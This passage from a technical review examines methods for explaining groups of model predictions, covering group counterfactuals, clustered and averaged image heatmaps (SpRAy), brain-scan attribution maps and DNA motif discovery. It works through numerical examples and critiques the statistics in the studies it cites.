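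Two measures are necessary because groups can differ in spread. Suppose the members of $A$ lie at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a one-dimensional plot, and those of $B$ lie at 8, 10 and 12. Adding 9.5 moves $A$ to 9.5, 10 and 10.5. With $\epsilon = 1$, correctness is 100%, but coverage is only 33% because nothing lands near 8 or 12. Moving $B$ towards $A$ instead swaps the two figures. This always happens if the model is linear, and in one of Reijnaers and colleagues' tests the figures were 0.934 and 0.974 in one direction and the reverse in the other.

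Reijnaers and colleagues first reran the original code, which covered synthetic data, single-cell data and several small standard datasets. They got identical results with the supplied models and mostly very similar results after retraining them, but coverage on the Iris dataset fell from 0.83 to 0.66. They attribute this drop to the clusters, which they had to select by hand on a slightly different plot. The explanation therefore depends partly on where the user draws the cluster boundaries.

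They then rewrote the method and applied it to other ways of making the plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear. A variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of model in the original paper, is a neural network. Isomap and locally linear embedding (LLE) are designed to flatten a curved surface on which the data may lie. The table shows mean correctness with no limit on the number of features. Coverage was usually almost the same.

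| Plotting method | Boston housing | Heart disease | Iris | Seeds | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| VAE | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Isomap | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| LLE | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Translations worked well on most of the PCA plots but poorly on several of the Isomap and LLE plots, where the groups may lie along a curve that no single translation can follow. Curvature isn't the whole explanation, though, since translations worked well on the Isomap plot of the seeds data and badly on the VAE plot.

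Shorter explanations were somewhat less accurate. On the PCA plot of the housing data, limiting each translation to five of the 13 features lowered correctness from 0.99 to 0.91.

On the wine data, the number of features made almost no difference. Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that a single feature is enough to explain these groups, but a correctness of 0.4 suggests that the translations mostly failed. Their grids of results include each group's translation to itself, which is nearly always correct, and with three groups these entries make up a third of the grid. If the reported means include them, doing nothing would score about 0.33, and correctness between different groups was about 0.1.

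One remedy they suggest is to multiply features as well as add to them, which would allow explanations such as "if your income were twice as big". This could match groups with different spreads and would still be easy to read. Rotations could match more complicated shapes, but would be harder to interpret.

### One change for several similar cases

A shared change can also explain why a classifier gave several similar inputs the same prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would alter its prediction, for example "if Tom had worked 50 hours a week instead of 43, he would have earned over $50,000". In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) look for one change that would alter the predictions for a whole group.

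The idea came from dairy farmers who were testing a model that predicts udder infections. The model might predict that five cows with similar blood-cell counts will all fall ill. Separate explanations might give 19 as the count at which one cow would be healthy and 74 as the count for another. The farmers thought they would learn more about patterns of illness in the herd from a common figure, such as 54 for all five.

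Averaging the individual explanations does not reliably produce a change that works. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50,000 euros or savings of at least 20,000. Two applicants each have an income of 40,000 and savings of 10,000. One is told to earn 10,000 more and the other to save 10,000 more. The average of these is to earn 5,000 more and save 5,000 more, which would get neither applicant approved, although either original change would work for both. *A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes an earlier method that avoids this problem by computing a counterfactual for each member of the group and selecting the one that works for the most members.

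Warren and colleagues' algorithm, Group-CF, uses the individual counterfactuals only to choose which features to change:

1. It generates a counterfactual for each member of a group of five and finds the features they change most often.
2. It samples values of these features from real training examples in the opposite class.
3. It gives every member the sampled values and runs the model.
4. It keeps the values that change the prediction for the most members.

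Group-CF gives all members the same target value, whereas TGT adds the same amount to each. If the target is 50 hours a week, someone who works 43 hours needs seven more and someone who works 22 needs 28 more. A shared target can work even when adding the same amount to everyone does not. Suppose a model predicts recovery for drug doses between 4 and 6, and two patients take 2 and 8. No single amount added to both doses would bring both into that range, and the average of the changes they need is zero, but a target of 5 works for both.

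### The user study

Warren and colleagues tested group counterfactuals with 207 people recruited online. Participants guessed whether each of 40 people in the Adult dataset earned over $50,000, and after each guess saw the model's prediction with an explanation. They then guessed the same for 40 new people without feedback. One set saw individual counterfactuals, another saw group counterfactuals, and the third saw group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

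| Measure | Individual | Group | Group with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new people | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust in the system | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

Accuracy rose from 79.5% in the first phase to 82.9% in the second, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.84), and the improvement did not differ significantly between conditions. The paper also found no significant overall difference in confidence, satisfaction or trust. It reports the same test result for confidence and satisfaction, apparently by mistake. The published means and standard deviations for satisfaction imply a p-value of about 0.06, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, mainly because ratings were higher with the hint.

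Warren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that group counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements". They rely on tests for a trend across three conditions, in the order individual counterfactuals, group counterfactuals, and group counterfactuals with a hint. The trend was significant for all four measures, but only the means for trust follow that order. The tests also treat the 40 questions, or the eight questionnaire items, as the sample instead of the 207 people, so they provide little evidence that the same order would appear with new participants.

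The study may have underestimated the benefit. Participants were already about 80% accurate in the first phase, which left little room for improvement, and they saw the members of different groups in a mixed order. Participants were more accurate on groups whose members appeared closer together (a correlation of 0.69 in the condition with the hint), but the correlation is based on only eight groups. The study also used only groups for which Group-CF had found a shared change, so it doesn't show how often one exists.

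### When members need different amounts

Even when all members need to move in the same direction, they may need to move by different amounts. Suppose three rejected applicants fall short of a bank's income threshold by 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 euros. The average shortfall is about 4,300 euros, and a raise of that size would help only two of them. A single raise that helps all three has to be 10,000 euros, ten times what the first applicant needs. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) notes that a single shift depends strictly on the farthest member.

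*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) solves this by sharing only the direction of the change. Each input $x_j$ moves to $x_j+k_j\delta$, where $\delta$ is the shared direction and $k_j$ is the smallest multiple that changes that input's prediction. The explanation consists of $\delta$ and a chart of the amounts, so the differences between members remain visible. In the example, the members are advised to earn 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 euros more.

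On a dataset of credit applications called HELOC, GLOBE-CE changed a neural network's prediction for 93% of the rejected inputs by moving them different amounts in one direction. AReS, an earlier method that looks for a small set of fixed rules, changed the prediction for 5.4%. The methods also differ in how they search and how they treat continuous features, so varying the amounts may not explain the whole gap.

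The amounts can also help reveal unfairness. Ley and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners whether a model made it harder for one sex to reverse a rejection. Seven of the eight who used GLOBE-CE described the bias correctly, compared with none of the eight who used AReS. Men and women faced different rules in this model, and the correct answer depended on how many people each rule affected. AReS did not show those numbers.

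A more recent benchmark in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also found that a fixed change often fails. On the Adult data, AReS succeeded for only 17% of inputs, while GLANCE, a method that finds changes for subgroups, succeeded about as often as methods that explain each input separately. *CEL* attributes this to the subgroups. But GLANCE also lets the amount of change vary, and it had perfect or near-perfect success even when it treated the whole dataset as one group. Varying the amount may therefore matter more than dividing the inputs.

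A change that alters the model's prediction can still be unrealistic. Furman and colleagues found that group changes tend to push members at the edge of a group into regions with little data, where the model's predictions are less trustworthy. T-CREx, another subgroup method, produced smaller and more plausible changes than GLANCE, but they rarely altered the prediction.

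## Averaged heatmaps of photographs and brain scans

Averaging scores pixel by pixel makes sense only after the photographs are aligned, or arranged so that each position shows the same thing in all of them. Without alignment, the same pixel may show a horse's ear in one photograph and sky in another, and an average of its scores describes neither. DNA segments need alignment for the same reason. A table of bank applicants is already aligned because the income column holds everyone's income, so an average score for income has a clear meaning.

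### How two sharp heatmaps become a blur

A heatmap is an attribution for an image, with one score per pixel, usually shown in colour. Suppose a classifier recognizes horses by their heads. Two photographs have nine pixels each, and the head covers four pixels in both, but in the second it is one pixel lower and one pixel further to the right.

| | First heatmap | Second heatmap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
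| Top row | 8 8 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 4 0 |
| Middle row | 8 8 0 | 0 8 8 | 4 8 4 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 8 8 | 0 4 4 |

Each heatmap marks the horse's head exactly. Their mean is a diagonal smear that peaks in the centre, with a squared error of 96 for each photograph. Shifting the second heatmap up and left by one pixel before averaging would reduce the error to 0. Averaging the photographs first and then explaining the result does not avoid the problem, because the averaged photograph shows two faint horses superimposed.

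*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognizes some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. But the average heatmap for ships highlights the centre of the image, which probably reflects where photographers place ships more than what the network uses.

### SpRAy: clustering heatmaps first

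Their remedy is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps before anyone summarizes them, much as GAM clusters attributions for tables. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, using LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20, by adding up the scores in each block of pixels.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and divide the resulting network of links into clusters.
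4. Find the classes with clearly separate clusters and show those clusters to a person.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

show how the links hold together, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters. Four heatmaps linked only in two pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two clusters. One extra link between the pairs changes these to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real clusters usually have a few such links between them, so SpRAy looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends the method to larger datasets, suggests using this gap to rank classes for inspection.

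The choice of clustering method is less well supported. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the original paper gives no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering to the alternatives.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes local patterns in different parts of an image. Their average precision on horses was nearly the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the test scores did not show that the two models worked differently.

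The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the other two, it relied on a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The paper compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

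Edits to individual photographs confirmed the finding. The classifier no longer recognized the horse in a photograph after the researchers removed the tag, and it predicted a horse when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's prediction.

A class-wide average would still have revealed the tag. In the paper's average heatmap for horses, the high scores lie along the bottom of the image and in the bottom left corner, where the tag usually is. A tag shows up more clearly in an average than a head does because its position hardly varies. But, like a bar in a SHAP importance chart, the average does not show how many inputs depend on the tag. It also cannot show that the classifier used tags for some photographs and hurdles for others.

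The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so SpRAy's more impressive result was finding a flaw they had missed. The neural network accepts only square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes these pixels are usually plain blue, and one cluster of heatmaps showed that the network treated such borders as evidence of an aeroplane. Replacing the padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change they tried. Adding sky-blue padding to photographs without aeroplanes raised the score on average.

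SpRAy still depends on alignment, because it compares heatmaps position by position. The two horse-head heatmaps above have a squared distance of 384 from each other but only 256 from a blank heatmap, so SpRAy would treat the same strategy in two places as two very different strategies. This may be why the tag produced two clusters, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. Shrinking the heatmaps further would make them more alike but also blur small features such as the tag. Finding no clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model has only one strategy.

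Even when heatmaps are perfectly aligned, their average can hide differences between the strategies behind them. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) explain one image with many versions of a network whose weights they draw at random, so each pixel corresponds to the same part of the image in every heatmap. For gradients and integrated gradients, averaging these heatmaps gives the same result as explaining the networks' average output, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For one picture of trousers, the researchers use SpRAy to divide the heatmaps into seven clusters and report each cluster's mean and size instead of a single average.

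### AggAtt: building aligned images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, create alignment by building the images themselves. They place four photographs in a two-by-two grid and ask each attribution method to explain the prediction for the one in the top left. A good heatmap should put its positive scores there. For a target photograph $t$, the localization score is

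$$L_t = \frac{\text{positive score inside photograph } t}{\text{positive score in the whole grid}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect heatmap and 0.25 for one that spreads its scores evenly.

AggAtt summarizes the results by sorting a method's heatmaps from the highest localization score to the lowest and averaging them within ranked bins. The outer bins are small, with the best 2% and the worst 2% at the ends, because most methods behaved consistently except at the extremes. The two middle bins each hold 45%. The averages are meaningful because the target always occupies the same quarter of the grid. Objects within that quarter are not aligned, so the averages can show which photograph receives attribution but not which part of it.

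In one version of the test, the network processes each photograph separately, so the other three cannot affect the prediction for the target. Any credit they get is certainly wrong. The bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the target, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class. The bins revealed three different patterns:

- The gradient multiplied by the input located the target almost perfectly.
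- Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their average gradients, highlighted both the top left and the bottom right. Averaging the gradients over the whole grid removes the information about which photograph mattered.
- RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, worked well for about half the grids and gave noisy heatmaps for the rest. A single average over all the grids would have mixed the two halves.

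In another version, the network processes the whole grid at once, which makes a poor localization score harder to interpret. When the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog can influence the prediction for the first, so a heatmap that highlights both may be correct. The worst bin therefore contains some faithful heatmaps as well as failures.

On this version, gradient-based heatmaps of the input pixels were so noisy that positive scores were nearly as common outside the target as inside it. Averaging each pixel's score with those of its neighbours helped a lot in the VGG11 network. Across images, the rank correlation between the localization scores of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM rose from 0.34 to 0.80. But this smoothing did not reliably help heatmaps made by multiplying the gradient by the input in networks with batch normalization, a step that recentres the signals between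 layers.

These tests used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so the results may not hold for images it classifies less confidently. Ordinary photographs also have no known target region that could be used to rank the heatmaps.

### From single scans to a group map

Brains vary in size and shape, but they have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. Software can therefore fit each scan to a standard template, so that each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) lies in about the same region in everyone. Researchers can then average heatmaps across people.

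Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models*, averaged heatmaps of brain scans from a network called DeepLight. The scans came from 100 people who looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools. They were made with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. DeepLight learned from 70 people's scans to predict which type of picture a person was looking at, and reached 69% accuracy on the other 30 people. Pandey, Doodipala and colleagues (2026), in *Rhamba*, followed a similar procedure with a newer type of network that distinguishes patients with schizophrenia or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from healthy people.

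| Step | DeepLight | Rhamba |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cases | Correctly classified scans | Correctly classified people |
| Compute attributions | LRP | Integrated gradients, squared |
| Average within a person | Over scans for one type of picture | Over time |
| Rescale the attributions | No separate step | Yes, before combining maps |
| Average across people | 30 test subjects | Test subjects and five training runs |
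| Apply a threshold | Top 10% of voxels | Highest values only |

Averaging within each person first gives everyone equal weight. If DeepLight had pooled all the scans, someone with 60 correctly classified scans would have counted three times as much as someone with 20.

Rescaling prevents people with large scores from dominating the average. Suppose two people's scores for two regions are (9, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). The plain mean, (4.55, 0.95), mostly describes the first person. Dividing each person's scores by their total before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which gives both people equal weight but discards the difference in how strongly the model responded. Squaring the scores, as Pandey and colleagues do, also discards their signs.

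A percentile threshold, such as showing only the top 10% of values, makes the map easier to read, but it highlights part of the map even when the values are random.

The template does not guarantee good alignment either. Pandey and colleagues measured the overlap between each person's brain and the template on a scale from 0 to 1, before resampling the scans to a common grid. The overlap averaged 0.94 in COBRE, the schizophrenia dataset, but only 0.62 in ADHD-200, the ADHD dataset, which combines scans from many sites. They excluded scans with an overlap of 0.85 or less from the network's initial training, but applied no such limit to these two datasets. Low overlap is a reason to check whether the same voxel shows the same region across people, although overlap measured before resampling does not give the exact error in the final map.

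### How well does the group map fit one person?

Thomas and colleagues report that the regions in one person's maps largely overlap with those in the group maps, but they give no figure for the overlap. They show it only for the person whose scans DeepLight classified most accurately, who is likely to be a favourable case.

A group mean can hide the voxels that matter most for each person. Suppose each of 30 people has a score of 10 at one voxel, in a different place for each person, and a score of 2 at a voxel they all share. In the group mean, the shared voxel scores 2 and each personal voxel scores 0.33. A threshold between these values would keep the shared voxel and remove the personal ones, although each person's own voxel scored five times as high as the shared one.

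The overlap is easy to calculate once the individual maps exist. If the group map and a person's map each keep their top 10% of voxels, the share of kept voxels they have in common is 1 for identical maps and about 0.1 for unrelated ones. Reporting this share for all 30 people would show how many of them the group map describes.

The paper compares individual maps with a meta-analysis of published brain studies, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a map marks exactly the same voxels as the meta-analysis. For bodies and faces, DeepLight's individual maps scored higher than those of three standard methods, but they scored lower for tools.

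### Agreement with anatomy

The result for tools shows why a map's agreement with known anatomy is a poor measure of how accurately it describes the model. Two of the standard methods also predict the type of picture, and they were right for only 47% and 37% of one person's scans on average, compared with 69% for DeepLight. Yet their maps for tools matched the literature better. Thomas and colleagues explain that DeepLight relied on the temporoparietal junction, which is outside the expected areas. If so, its map scored badly because it described the network correctly. A map copied from a textbook could also score well without anyone running the network.

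Pandey and colleagues also interpret their maps by comparing them with brain networks that earlier studies linked to schizophrenia and ADHD. This comparison alone does not show that a model has learned a pattern that holds for patients elsewhere, because a map can highlight plausible regions even when the model has not learned one. In separate tests, ADHD models with 93% accuracy on their training data averaged 47.5% on people from sites outside that data, about the same as guessing.

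Different attribution methods can also produce different plausible maps. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used recordings from 140 people, half of them with depression. The recordings were aligned across people because the 19 electrodes were at standard points on the scalp. The researchers averaged absolute attributions over time, then within each person, and finally across five trained models. The group maps from five attribution methods agreed only partly, and those from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, differed most from the others. The patterns were broadly consistent with earlier studies of depression, but this cannot show which map best describes the models.

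### Leaving out the errors

Thomas and colleagues keep only correctly classified scans because they consider a model's explanations meaningful only if it has learned to classify accurately. This is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the brain, but the average then describes the model's behavior only on scans it classifies correctly.

Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 face scans correctly. One region contributes +4 to the score for "face" in each of those scans and −4 in each of the other 30. Over the correct scans, the average is +4 with no variance, so the region seems to support the right answer every time. Over all 100 scans, which show how the network treats face scans in general, the average is +1.6 and the variance is 13.4. The average over the correct scans explains only the network's successes and would mislead someone whose scan the network misclassified.

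Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. Suppose a model either recognizes a case or guesses at random. With two equally common answers and 66% accuracy, it recognizes 32% of cases and guesses another 34% correctly, so just over half of its correct answers are guesses. Pandey and colleagues' selected ADHD models have about this accuracy, though always answering "healthy" would do nearly as well, because healthy people make up 63% of that dataset. DeepLight distinguishes four types of picture with 69% accuracy, so under the same assumption only about 15% of its correct answers would be guesses.

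The selection can also leave very few people. COBRE has 146 people, about 15 of them in the test set, and the selected models classified only 10 or 11 of those correctly in a typical run.

Selecting only correctly classified inputs also does not remove those the model got right for bad reasons. The horse classifier was right about the photographs with copyright tags, so this selection would have kept them.

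### Deleting the group's regions from one person's scan

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, write that the field has no agreed way to validate explanations of this kind. Deleting the group map's top voxels from a new person's scan and measuring how far the model's output falls would test how faithful the map is to the model for that person. That fall could be compared with the falls from deleting the same number of voxels ranked highest in the person's own map, and the same number chosen at random.

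In the example with 30 people, if the scores correctly predict the effect of deleting each voxel, removing the group map's top voxel would lower each person's output by 2, while removing the top voxel of the person's own map would lower it by 10. The group map would do better than a random choice for everyone, but it would miss most of what the model used. The test should include people whom the model misclassified, because an average over correct cases is least likely to describe them.

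## DNA models: averaging sequences and averaging attribution maps

Cells switch genes on and off partly through transcription factors, proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA. Each factor recognizes a pattern of letters called its motif. AP-1, for example, binds TGAGTCA. Biologists train networks to predict how active a stretch of DNA is from its letters, often a few hundred or a few thousand of them. They then compute attributions to see which letters the prediction depends on.

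The network takes each DNA letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. The letter present gets a 1 and the other three get 0. This one-hot coding makes it possible to average sequences.

### Average letters and average scores

Suppose a network outputs 4 if a sequence starts with TG and 0 otherwise. It does this by multiplying the input for T in the first position by the input for G in the second. A group contains the sequences TGAC, TGAC, TCAC and AGAC. With a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients gives T and G a score of 2 each in both copies of TGAC, and gives every letter in the other two sequences a score of 0.

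| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 75% T, 25% A | 75% G, 25% C | 100% A | 100% C |
| Mean attribution | T: 1 | G: 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean input is a table of letter frequencies, and no DNA molecule has three-quarters of a T. Its most consistent letters are the final A and C, which the network ignores. The mean attribution correctly gives them no credit. (Explaining the mean input instead would give T and G 1.125 each, because the two orders of averaging differ on a product.)

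Neither row shows that the network needs T and G together. A network that independently added 4/3 for the T and 4/3 for the G would have the same mean attribution.

### TF-MoDISco: finding and aligning motifs

The four sequences above are already aligned, but in a genome the same motif can appear at any position and on either strand of the DNA. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a method that finds the motifs first and then averages them:

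1. It adds up the attributions in a sliding window and keeps the windows whose totals stand out from noise, by default between 3% and 20% of them. Each surviving window, with a few extra letters on either side, becomes a segment called a seqlet.
2. It slides pairs of seqlets past each other, on both strands, and records their similarity at the best alignment.
3. It clusters the seqlets with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
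4. Starting with the highest-scoring seqlet in each cluster, it adds the others one at a time at the position where they fit best. It averages both the letters and the attributions at each position.

TF-MoDISco then adjusts the edges of the seqlets and repeats the clustering. The sliding in step 2 solves the problem SpRAy had when horses' heads were in different places in different photographs.

The measure of similarity in step 2 is designed to keep one large score from dominating the comparison. For two lists of scores $x$ and $y$, it is

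$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\operatorname{sign}(y_i)\min(|x_i|,|y_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|,|y_i|)}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues compare the list (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two others. The first matches it only at the 4 and has zeros elsewhere, while the second matches it everywhere except at the 4, where it has a zero. Ordinary correlation is higher for the first list (0.98 against 0.87), but the new measure is higher for the second (0.64 against 0.36).

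The comparison also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate how much each absent letter would contribute if it replaced the one present. Two seqlets with different letters can therefore match if the network is sensitive to the same pattern in both.

As a final check for averages that combine two motifs, TF-MoDISco tries to divide each cluster in two, averages each half and keeps the division if the correlation between the two averages is below 0.8. This catches large mixtures, but it compares only averages, so it does not show how well any single seqlet fits. Rare motifs can also disappear, because by default TF-MoDISco breaks up any cluster with fewer than 30 seqlets and moves the seqlets that are similar enough into a larger cluster.

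### Two matrices for one motif

The averaged letters form a position frequency matrix, and the averaged attributions form a contribution weight matrix. JASPAR, a public database of motifs, has published frequency matrices for over 20 years. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) adds a collection with both kinds of matrix. It covers 240 human transcription factors and draws on 1,259 networks, each trained on one experiment that measured where a factor binds.

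A frequency matrix describes the DNA in the chosen segments, so a letter can be common in them only because it is common in that part of the genome. A contribution matrix describes how one network uses the letters, so it can change with the network or the attribution method. Comparing the two can identify a letter that nearly every site shares but the network doesn't use, like the final C in the example.

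Ovek Baydar and colleagues point out that frequency matrices treat every position as independent and ignore the surrounding DNA. A contribution matrix also has one number per letter at each position, so it cannot show which letters matter only in combination. The network may have used such combinations when it scored each sequence, but the average does not record them.

Cutting out the segments also discards the distances between them. If two sites increase a gene's activity only when they are 50 letters apart, TF-MoDISco can return two clear motifs without any sign that the spacing matters. TF-MoDISco can keep a pair together if both sites fit in one seqlet. *ChromBPNet*, which describes networks that predict how accessible DNA is to proteins, reports joint motifs for pairs of factors such as GATA1 and TAL1.

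Researchers can recover some of the lost information by searching the genome for matches to each averaged matrix and recording their positions. Weak sites often resemble the average less closely, so *Transfer learning reveals sequence determinants of the quantitative response* describes lowering the matching thresholds to include them. Incomplete versions of one motif often matched several matrices, so the researchers kept only the best match.

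### How much single sites differ from the average

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, measured each attribution map's distance from the group's mean map, which they called its attribution variation. This distance directly measures the mean's fidelity to members. To compute it for each of several transcription factors, they took 50 places in a genome that contain the same core motif, aligned the maps and rescaled them to remove differences in overall strength.

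They used this measure to test SQUID, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions for 100,000 altered copies of a sequence. SQUID's maps were generally closer to their mean than the other methods' maps were to theirs. Low variation alone does not make SQUID more accurate, but they also report that it better predicted the effects of changing single letters.

The average over 50 places for the factor Nanog showed the motif and a weak preference for A and T at regular intervals around it. Individual maps had many other features. Seitz and colleagues think that some of these are real, since binding sites often cluster, and that many others are noise. Averaging removes both, so the result shows what the 50 places share but may omit other binding sites that matter at only one of them.

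### SEAM: variants of one sequence

SEAM, a later method from the same team, avoids the alignment problem by starting from a single sequence. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (October 2025), Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues usually generate 100,000 variants of that sequence, in which each letter has a 10% chance of changing. They compute an attribution map for every variant, usually with DeepSHAP, then cluster the maps and average them within each cluster. They usually form the clusters by repeatedly merging the pair that adds least to the variance within clusters.

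SEAM also summarizes the letters at each position in a cluster by their entropy, the measure of spread that GALE applies to classes. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 bits if every variant has the same letter and 2 bits if all four letters are equally common. At a position that has no influence on the clustering, the letters keep the proportions that random mutation gave them. The original letter has a share of 0.9, and the other three split the remaining 0.1 equally. Adding up $-p\log_2 p$ over these four shares gives the background entropy:

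$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-3\times\frac{0.1}{3}\log_2\frac{0.1}{3}\approx 0.137+0.491\approx 0.63$$

Entropy is 0 bits both when a letter never changes and when it always changes to the same new letter. To distinguish these cases, SEAM also reports the share of variants whose letter differs from the original.

| Letters at one position in a cluster | Entropy (bits) | Share changed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
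| 100% original | 0 | 0% | The cluster needs this letter |
| 90% original, 3.3% each of the others | 0.63 | 10% | The position is neutral |
| 25% of each letter | 2 | 75% | The cluster has lost a motif here |
| 100% one new letter | 0 | 100% | The new letter creates a motif |

Real clusters are less extreme. *Decoding the Mechanistic Impact of Genetic Variation on Regulatory Sequences* (Seitz, 2025) shows a cluster with a lost motif where the entropy at one position is 1.85 bits. With only three letters, the entropy could not exceed 1.58 bits, so some variants in the cluster must still have the original letter there. This makes sense because changing any one of several letters can destroy a binding site, and the others may stay intact.

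The averaged map shows which letters contribute to the prediction in a cluster and whether they raise or lower it, while the letter statistics show which mutations the cluster's members share. SEAM and TF-MoDISco do not feed the averaged letters back into the network, so they avoid explaining an impossible input.

### Separating motifs from the background

Seitz and colleagues noticed that the maps also contained a diffuse signal that hardly changed from cluster to cluster. To isolate it, SEAM takes each cluster's averaged map and sets the scores to zero wherever the entropy is below about 0.31 bits, half the background level. These positions define the cluster, usually because they contain a motif. SEAM then averages the resulting maps over all clusters to get the background, rescales it to fit each cluster, and subtracts it.

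For example, suppose the background contributes 1 at some position, and a motif there adds 4 in one cluster but is missing from two others. The clusters' averaged scores at that position are 5, 1 and 1. SEAM replaces the 5 with 0. The published description suggests that this zero counts in the average, which would make the estimated background about 0.67. Subtracting that without rescaling would leave 4.33 for the motif instead of 4. The estimate would be worse for a motif that most clusters preserve, because most of the scores at its positions would be replaced with zeros.

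Subtracting the background sharpened the motifs at the promoter of the human gene PPIF (the region where a cell starts to read the gene), and they then closely matched JASPAR entries. The background there followed the share of G and C in the DNA, while in fruit flies it was often rich in A and T. The background was similar across attribution methods, mutation rates from 1% to 40% and networks trained on different parts of the data.

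The background was also similar for networks trained on two different laboratory measures of DNA accessibility, which makes an artefact of either measurement less likely. Seitz and colleagues therefore think the background reflects a real property of the DNA, though they do not know which. But the networks all had the same design, so the comparison cannot rule out a bias from that design.

### Mutations that switch mechanism

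In one cluster of variants of a fruit-fly sequence, every variant had a particular A changed to a C. That change turned an AP-1 site, which increases activity, into a site for the repressor TTK, and the predicted activity fell drastically. Only about 3.3% of all variants have this mutation, so an average over the whole library would hardly show the new site. In another cluster, a pair of mutations moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right, and the predicted activity stayed about the same.

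In a third example, from the promoter of the human gene PIK3R3, two mutations together created a motif called a CAAT box, which increased the predicted activity and reversed the direction in which the cell would read the DNA. Seitz and colleagues ran the network with each mutation alone and found little effect from either. This confirms that the network responds to the combination, an interaction that an additive attribution map of the original sequence could not show.

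The size of the library limits which combinations SEAM can find. At a mutation rate of 10%, about 110 of 100,000 variants should have any given pair of new letters, but only about four should have any given set of three, which is too few for a reliable average.

Seitz and colleagues report that their findings held up when they changed the number of clusters, clustering algorithm, library size, mutation rate or attribution method. They found similar patterns with networks trained on other kinds of data.

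These checks apply to whole clusters rather than their individual members. The paper shows the range of predicted activity in each cluster but does not report how far the individual maps are from the average. The clustering method already uses the within-group variance, so this spread would be easy to report. The paper also does not test whether the averaged map or a variant's own map better predicts the effect of changing that variant.

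This matters when interpreting a patient's mutation, because the averaged map for a cluster describes sequences that differ from the original at many positions, while the patient's DNA may differ at only one. At the usual mutation rate, a variant of a 249-letter sequence has about 25 changes on average, and almost every variant has more than ten. A simple remedy, as in the CAAT-box check, is to make only the mutation of interest and run the network again.

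### Testing averaged maps against laboratory data

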